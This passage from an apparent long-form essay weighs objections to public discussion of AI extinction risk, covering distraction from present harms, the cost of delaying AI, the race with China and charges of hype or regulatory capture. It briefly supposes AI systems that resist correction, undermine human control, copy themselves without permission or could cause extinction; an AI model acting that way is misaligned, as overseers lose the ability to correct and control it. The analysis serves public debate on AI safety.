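Newer evidence suggests that most people don't find extinction very gripping anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. In their view, warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They wrote the paper to help campaigners mobilise people, so they were looking for what persuades. But if they are right, extinction draws less public attention than present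 harms do, and safety advocates who talk only about extinction are making a mistake.

### Money and staff

Displacement is more plausible for money, because a donor cannot spend the same dollar twice. Since 2023, OpenAI has offered grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, and AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, cites them as a sign of where resources go. The grants show that OpenAI gave this research some priority, but they displaced research on bias only if the company would otherwise have funded it, and it might not have.

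The same question arises about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose where to do good, and a large funder of AI safety work. Many of its donors also give to global health, and some of their money might have bought mosquito nets if they had never heard of existential risk from AI. In that case, safety work diverts money that would have helped people with malaria, but it takes nothing from groups working on biased algorithms. This objection is different from the usual distraction argument, and stronger.

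Grunewald's figures for 2023 show no sign that groups working on present harms were losing funders. In August of that year, after the wave of warnings about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

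These are a few grants from one year, and foundations decide slowly, so a change in attitudes in the spring might not have affected their budgets by the autumn. The grants might also have been larger without competition from extinction risk. But they do rule out the idea that talk of extinction had immediately cut off funding for work on present harms.

It is harder to trace whether AI safety draws people away from work on present harms than whether it draws away grants. The critics are probably right that some displacement happens, since a graduate student who spends a career on superintelligence won't spend it auditing welfare software. But many people choose safety research because of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and without it they might have gone into quantum physics or finance.

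### Lawmaking

Critics have said most about the distraction of legislators, whose time is limited. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies' research reports direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios. They complained that executives' meeting with President Biden that summer produced "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at theoretical dangers and neglected real ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

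The laws and orders of the period don't fit this complaint well. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had worried that attention to existential risk would distract legislators, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the complaint better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns, but he thinks it reasonable for an international meeting to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone.

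In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because smaller, specialised models could prove just as harmful. In this case, work on a catastrophic-risk bill did not stop bills on present harms from becoming law. But this is only one state, and nobody can say what else its legislators might have passed in the time they spent on the vetoed bill.

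The two causes can also fail together. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending both its civil rights provisions and its rules for the most powerful models.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered two kinds of distraction, that of individuals and that of the groups that influence policy, and did not think events had borne out either. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

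### If some distraction is real

Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. As they reconstruct the objection, its conclusion is only that such talk distracts, but Nature ran a headline telling people to stop talking. To justify stopping, the objector has to show that the harm from the distraction outweighs the value of the discussion.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He accuses Nature's editors of dismissing leading researchers' concerns about AI as "fearmongering narratives" when they did not have the expertise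 to show that the risk was anywhere near that low.

Price is right that the editors needed an estimate and gave none. But his rule only determines when a danger deserves some attention. The editors objected to how much attention the danger was getting, and a danger that deserves some attention can still get too much. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, and recommends that one community handle both kinds of risk so that it can choose between them sensibly.

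Suppose that hearings on extinction delay a law on medical chatbots by a year, and 200 people die as a result. We calculated earlier that reducing a 0.1% risk of extinction by a thousandth would save 8,000 expected lives. If the hearings achieve that much, they are worth holding. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the same work saves only 80 expected lives, and the chatbot law should come first. Grunewald similarly thinks the argument about distraction is itself a distraction from the question of how large the various risks are. He is mostly right, although people who agreed on the risks would still need to know whether time spent on one reduces the time spent on the other.

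### Blaming people instead of machines

A related objection, the Argument from Human Frailty again, is that the real problem is the people who build and use AI. It holds that curing human failings would remove the threat and is worth doing anyway. Some supporters also argue, as *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) does, that a "rogue human" using AI could do any harm a rogue AI might do by itself, but much earlier, and is far more likely to do it.

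Misuse may well be more urgent than loss of control, and that is a good reason to work on it first. But misuse is part of AI safety, and some of the same work helps with both problems. To find out whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon, a laboratory has to measure what the model can do. It needs the same measurement to judge how dangerous the model would be if nobody controlled it.

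People do have other reasons to be careful, but those reasons may justify much less care than an existential risk would. Suppose a company expects a careless release to cost it $10 million in fines and lost customers. Those losses give it a reason to spend up to $10 million on prevention, even if the release could also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else. Someone has to study the larger harm to know that the company's ordinary precautions fall short. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. Leading experts disagree wildly about the risk, so at least some of them must be badly wrong, and nobody knows how to cure that frailty.

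Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes a more useful version of the objection in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He blames AI's harms on reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence. He wants these companies to build useful products and follow ordinary safety procedures, but he thinks they are too committed to their vision to reform themselves, so he calls for outside intervention. His argument supports regulating AI companies even though he completely rejects the idea of superintelligence.

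### Shared remedies and competing ones

Safety advocates often reply that present and future harms have the same causes, so work on one helps with the other. This argument has some merit. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats private companies' power over AI as the problem, whether or not AI ever causes extinction.

Independent auditing, for example, can help with both present harms and later ones. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An essay in Time argues that a strong auditing system could find this kind of bias and also catch later failures, such as an AI that undermines human control or copies itself without permission. Both kinds of audit need a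 law that lets outsiders examine a company's systems, and officials who can act on the findings. Someone who wants audits for bias therefore has a reason to support audits for these later failures, and an objector who agrees is no longer arguing that AI safety shouldn't be discussed.

The remedies compete in other places. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which could help people who face discrimination now but may do little to stop a very capable system from pursuing the wrong goal. An engineer who spends a month on this has one less month to test whether the system resists correction. Similarly, a law that covers only the largest models targets the systems that safety researchers fear most but exempts a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. An objector can use such cases to refute anyone who claims that the two agendas never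 conflict.

### Whose harms get heard

The critics' strongest point is about who takes part in the discussion. Extinction would kill executives and ministers along with everyone else, so powerful people speak up about the risk. Wrongly refused welfare payments and noisy data centres mostly affect people who aren't invited to summits. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they too have some access to power.

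Vivid stories also make a risk easier to discuss. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic said that books like Bostrom's make the dangers of AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

Both sides of this debate overlook some groups. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do to poorer countries, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. Safety work can also do harm. An OpenAI contractor paid workers in Kenya about $2 an hour or less to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less abusive.

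Gebru makes a similar point about AI systems themselves. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she says that the internet text used to train them "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. The research on distraction has a related gap, because Hoes and Gilardi surveyed only Americans and Britons. Their results can't show whether warnings of extinction distract people in Nairobi from other concerns.

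This gives people in poor countries a claim to a say in which dangers should be addressed first. It doesn't make an AI catastrophe less likely, and they would not escape one. A government holding an inquiry into AI risk can act on that claim by hearing from content moderators and people who live beside data centres, as well as from the companies' chief executives.

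## Answering the claim that safety talk costs progress

Other critics worry less about the people AI harms now, who are the concern of the distraction argument, than about the people it could save. They expect fear to slow the technology down and think the delay will do more damage than the danger would. In the test p × r × L > c, their c is the cures, wealth and security that people lose by waiting.

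### Andreessen's manifesto and Vance's speech

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first widely used web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published a fierce version of this view in October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of what he calls a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. The manifesto therefore dismisses the subject of AI safety itself as propaganda.

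Andreessen's best evidence is nuclear power. He blames its slow growth on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have, so he is probably right that too much caution led to many deaths. But researchers had to study reactor accidents, radiation and air pollution for decades before anyone could show that the caution was excessive.

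The manifesto makes no such comparison for AI. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The first question is only partly fair, since limits on the most capable general models could also delay medical research that uses them. The second points to a real gap in the manifesto's argument. If a death from delay is murder, then launching a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts, on average, to 80 million murders, which is more than the number of people who die in a year from all causes.

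Vice President JD Vance made a milder case at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* reports that he began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

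Yet in the same speech, Vance complained that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power. He said his administration would block such efforts "full stop", according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Keeping dangerous systems away from thieves is a standard part of AI safety, so Vance was discussing AI safety without calling it that.

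### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, or roughly 0.7%. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.7% of the people now alive, while extinction would cost the lives of all of them. So the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. More generally, a delay is worthwhile for people now alive if

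Δ > m × s × t

Here Δ is the fall in the probability of extinction, m is the share of people who die each year, s is the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, and t is the length of the delay in years. The answer changes a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the assumptions | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points |
| AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
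| Each person saved gains 10 years of life, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.2 points |
| Extinction would also prevent the lives of ten future people for each person alive today | 0.06 points |
| The delay lasts five years | 3.5 points |
| Only a healthy 20-year-old's survival counts | 0.07 points |
| Only an 80-year-old's survival counts | about 5 points |

Starting work on a new medicine a year late pushes back every later stage by a year too. Defenders of delay sometimes reply that new medicines take years to test anyway, but long testing doesn't make up for the late start.

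The starting risk matters more than anything in the table. On the basic assumptions, someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 0.5% should reject a year's delay, because removing all of that risk would gain less than the roughly 0.7 points needed to justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept the delay if it removes at least 1/28 of the risk. Two people can therefore agree about the value of curing disease but disagree about whether to wait.

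### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who told the story of Pascal and the mugger, did more than almost anyone to make existential risk an academic subject, but his latest work on it alarmed some of his admirers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, pointing out that everyone now alive is going to die and that about 170,000 people die every day.

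His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

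Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research brings the risk down. The best waiting time in his basic model is

T = (1/k) × ln[ p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk of launching today, k is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 20% justifies waiting about eight months, and a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting 9.4 years.

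The eight-month figure depends on a simplification that overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces a life expectancy of 40 years. Only about 0.7% of people actually die each year, since most people are young and death rates climb steeply with age. Using 0.7% in the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 12 years. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they get older, but 0.7% is much closer to the true rate for the next few years.

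The model's result also depends on how much people value the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% and no progress on safety, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if a year of life counts the same whenever it comes, but never to launch if people discount future years by 3% annually.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have a finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

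The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which a surgeon would need from a patient, or about future generations or most of what people actually want. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another defended the focus on living people, arguing that falling birth rates and most people's spending show little concern for distant descendants.

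Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a sensible view, but that he does not think they are all that matters. He also warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. People who quote the 97% figure as advice to hurry ignore both points.

### Whether caution hands the lead to China

Andreessen writes that "technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals", and people usually conclude that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. People who fear AI make this argument too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei of Anthropic rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026).

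How much a rival gains by going first depends on whether the rival faces the same danger. If the main danger is a government using AI for war or surveillance, the lead is valuable, and losing it could be terrible. If the danger is loss of control, a Chinese system that nobody could control would threaten China as much as the United States. China's leaders would have their own reason to be careful. But they might not believe in the danger, and their mistake could kill Americans too.

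Suppose that an American company is sure to build superintelligence first if it hurries, with a risk of catastrophe a. Being careful lowers its risk to b but creates a probability k that a rival gets there first, with risk c. Slowing down then reduces the overall risk if

(1 − k) × b + k × c < a

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's strategy with illustrative odds that amount to a 20% risk if Anthropic hurries and a 40% risk if a competitor does. If taking more care would cut Anthropic's risk to 15%, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the chance that it lets the competitor get ahead is below 20%. If the competitor is no more reckless than a hurried Anthropic, so that its risk is also 20%, slowing down reduces the overall risk unless the competitor is certain to get ahead.

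This leaves out the harm of living under a victorious dictatorship. If that would be a tenth as bad as extinction, c rises from 40% to the equivalent of 46%, and the limit on k falls from 20% to about 16%. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction should accept almost no risk of losing the lead.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks this is enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead would last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he therefore calls for a pause in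 AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

The race is a strong reason against a long halt by one country, but also a reason to seek an agreement. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Governments can't negotiate an agreement if they refuse to discuss the danger.

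### How much Anthropic's delay slowed AI

People who argue against discussing AI safety assume that it slows AI down, and Anthropic recently provided an example. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protecting the weights also makes the model harder for a foreign government to steal, which was one of Vance's concerns in Paris.

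Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Lifland reports that, in his group's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The postponement is shorter than the delay itself because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If cures also arrive two and a half days later, the delay needs to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000, to break even for people now alive. Even if cures arrive six weeks later, it needs to lower the risk by only about 0.08 points.

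These estimates come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and they do not show that the delay made anything safer. One reader of the announcement asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström, 2026).

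Amodei wants a law that would require all the leading companies to wait like this for 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the shorter period on superintelligence. To be worthwhile, a 126-day delay would need to lower the risk by about 0.24 points, much more than Anthropic's six-week delay would need to. So safety advocates shouldn't claim that caution doesn't slow progress. The employees' statement, Amodei's first call for a slowdown and the training delay came within about four months of one another, and it would be odd to insist that the talk had nothing to do with the delay.

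Other safety work needn't delay anything. Outside evaluators can inspect a company while it continues its research, and governments can exchange reports of incidents. Safety research can even bring the benefits of AI sooner. In Bostrom's basic model, a starting risk of 50% justifies a wait of 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, but only 3.9 years if it halves each year. Anyone who wants superintelligence soon and takes the risk seriously therefore has a good reason to want faster safety research.

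Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He feels the harm that delay can do, but he still wants AI to develop more slowly.

### Whether the cost of delay ever justifies silence

This argument is mostly about which policy to choose, since it can be decisive against a ten-year ban but carries little weight against a two-week wait. A useful reply is to ask which measure the objector expects to slow AI down, and by how much, because a specific answer, such as "requiring a licence for every new model would delay progress by a year", starts a discussion of AI safety.

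The argument can support silence in one situation, when the risk of extinction is low and discussion could backfire. Suppose that public discussion has a one in ten chance of frightening governments into a ten-year halt that makes nobody safer. On the basic assumptions, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 0.7, or 0.7 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 1% and discussion would remove a tenth of it, the gain is only 0.1 points, so silence is better. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it gains 2 points, so discussion is well worth having.

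The argument rests on more than numbers, since Andreessen can point to nuclear power as a case where fear did lasting damage. Bostrom also lists ways that merely calling for a pause could backfire, such as intensifying competition between countries or discrediting the people who gave the warning if no catastrophe followed. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that selfish developers would accept larger risks than humanity should, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always make the world safer. That is a reason to be careful about who gets certain techniques, but it doesn't apply to public debate about the danger.

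Objectors can't know that silence is better without estimating the risk, how much discussion reduces it, and how likely governments are to overreact. They can get those estimates only from the discussion they want to stop. Silence also wouldn't prevent a panic. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hardened opposition to nuclear power, and a serious accident could harden opposition to AI. A government that had never discussed moderate rules for AI would then be more likely to impose a ban.

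## Answering the claim that the warnings are hype, self-interest or a cult

Some people dismiss AI safety because they distrust those who warn about it, regardless of any delay or distraction it might cause. In the test p × r × L > c, they dispute the evidence for p. They make four main accusations: that AI companies advertise danger to make their products seem powerful, that the companies want rules to shut out rivals, that rich donors paid for the concern, and that the believers form a cult. People often make several of these accusations at once, although a company that is lying about the danger is unlikely to be full of people who sincerely believe in it.

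### Danger as advertising

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the warnings are hype in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In their view, promises of an AI paradise and fears of extinction are two versions of the same hype, because both assume that the companies are building something enormously powerful. Investors who hear that a product might end civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough for ordinary business tasks. Critics also point to GPT-2, which probably got more press for being withheld as dangerous than it would have got from an ordinary release.

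Some researchers worry about hype too. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. About 5% named hype, and 3% named existential risk.

Airlines and drug companies avoid advertising danger, but arms manufacturers don't, and armies buy AI. The charge therefore gives a believable reason why an AI company might not mind frightening people, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. To show that, Bender and Hanna also need to claim that the systems are much weaker than their makers say. This claim has become harder to defend, since recent models can finish some tasks that take a person a working week. Their case about exaggeration is stronger, because the companies' own records show agents doing much worse on everyday work than the best-known charts suggest.

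### Rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of self-interest in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had just published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape the rules that govern it to its own advantage. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

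Regulatory capture can work through fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in sales would spend all of it. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave critics a reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. Some distrust is reasonable when a company praises regulation in general but resists the regulation actually proposed.

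Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a 2025 California law, is evidence against Sacks's claim that the firm is plotting against start-ups. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic has to meet them and a start-up doesn't.

Calls for a general slowdown are harder to judge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and they want the tools for a slowdown that would bind their own employers. But a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits whichever one is ahead. Critics in China have applied the same reasoning to countries, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, which quotes the description "Cold War tactic".

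Even proof of regulatory capture would not show that AI is safe, because a firm may seek favourable rules about a real danger. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold more. Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, with safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. Tobacco regulation shows why the comparison does not refute the concern about AI. In 2009 Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would protect the leading brand. They may well have been right about the company's motive, but that motive did not change the fact that cigarettes cause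 cancer.

Someone who fears regulatory capture therefore has good reason to read a bill closely, ask for exemptions for small firms, and keep incumbents off the committee that issues licences, all of which are part of discussing AI safety.

### Concern that donors paid for

In 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close ties to effective altruism. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. So the same fortune has supported AI companies, research on their dangers and advice to the politicians who might regulate them.

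Those facts show that donors influence the field. They can decide which questions a young researcher can make a living studying, and a student who wants to show that AI would not resist correction may find fewer grants than one who wants to show that it would. The number of institutes and papers on AI risk is therefore poor evidence of how large the risk is, and safety advocates shouldn't cite it to show that the risk is large.

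The money does not explain where the idea came from, since Norbert Wiener published his warning in *Science* 24 years before Moskovitz was born. It is also hard to tell from a grant whether the donor bought an opinion or funded someone who already held it. One check is whether researchers who receive none of this money share the concern, and surveys provide some evidence on that.

### The believers as a sect

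Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the fourth charge its most scholarly form in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym lists seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body
- Extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s
- singularitarianism, which expects superintelligence to transform the world and often hopes to hasten it
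- cosmism, which in its modern form wants minds to spread through the universe
- Rationalism, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same dream of a technological utopia inspires both the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it. They think that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose instead. They do not conclude that AI is harmless, and anyone who quotes them to show that there is nothing to discuss has misread them.

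The personal connections are real. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. But the acronym groups Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, with Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it. Their shared intellectual origins would discredit both equally, so they cannot help anyone choose between the two men's conclusions.

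Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that fear of superintelligence had the marks of a religion for programmers, with a godlike being, an end of the world and a hope of living forever. He also thought it flattered clever people by casting them as heroes. He distinguished such arguments about the people who hold an idea from arguments about the idea itself. In his example, people in robes announce that a UFO is coming, and a sensible person can dismiss them without refuting their astronomy.

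The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, answered him point by point. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* sorts his talk into 11 arguments about AI and 11 about its believers, one of them labelled "Religion 2.0". The reply to the second group is that a good argument has to work better against false claims than against true ones. One can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Probability theory makes this exact:

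odds after = odds before × P(sign | claim true) / P(sign | claim false)

Suppose that 80% of false prophecies of doom come with jargon, devotion and talk of salvation, and that 40% of true ones do too. Finding these signs then halves the odds that a prophecy is true. A listener who had put the risk at 10% should lower that estimate to about 5%, which is a substantial reduction but still leaves a risk well worth discussing.

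MIRI accepts that appearances count at first, but holds that they matter much less once a listener has heard the arguments. That is true only of listeners who can tell a sound argument from a clever bad one. Scott Alexander, who is not hostile to MIRI, argued in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that most people can't do this in an unfamiliar field, and that they are often wise to ignore a case they can't fault. Cegłowski's audience could reasonably have ignored the arguments for this reason. For such people, the more useful part of MIRI's reply is its list of established scientists who took the problem seriously, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

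### When motive matters

Judging a claim false because of who makes it, or why, is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The daydream was a bad reason to believe it, but benzene does have a ring structure. Similarly, "Anthropic profits from fear, so the danger isn't real" is a bad argument even if Anthropic does profit from fear.

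Motive does matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and an insider then says that secret test results are terrifying. If insiders are four times as likely to say this when the danger is real, the formula raises the listener's estimate to about 17%. Then the listener learns that this insider would have said the same thing either way, to raise the share price. That makes the two probabilities in the fraction equal, so the testimony is worthless and the estimate returns to 5%. It goes no lower, because learning that a witness is unreliable in this way is not evidence against the claim.

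Much of the case for concern doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Readers can check for themselves the reasoning that an agent can't finish its task after someone switches it off. Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, has described being attacked by OpenAI's models. But some of the most frightening claims do require trust, such as an insider's estimate of the chance of extinction that doesn't show how the number was reached, so Ball's complaint about unreliable insiders was partly justified.

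### Alexander's reply to the corporate plot

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls it "clearly false" that the warnings are marketing, a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

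His evidence about the leaders is good. In October 2013, Dario Amodei did not work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That month he discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose transcript fills 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they would cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

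Similarly, Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither man can have invented the fear to promote a company he did not yet have. But with billions of dollars now at stake, they may repeat it partly because it helps their companies, even if they sincerely believe it.

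The 2013 transcript also gives the critics some support. Holden Karnofsky, who later directed Open Philanthropy's grants, took part in the discussion too. Someone who suspects a small circle of believers with a rich patron would expect to find such a meeting. The charges of greed and cultishness are worth treating separately, because evidence against the first can support the second.

| Evidence | Advertising or shutting out rivals | Donors' money | Sect |
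|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders gave warnings before they had companies | Counts against | Says little | Fits the charge |
| Employees gave up pay to speak out | Counts against | Says little, unless donors then hire them | Fits the charge |
| Researchers with no stake are concerned | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against, if they have barely thought about it |

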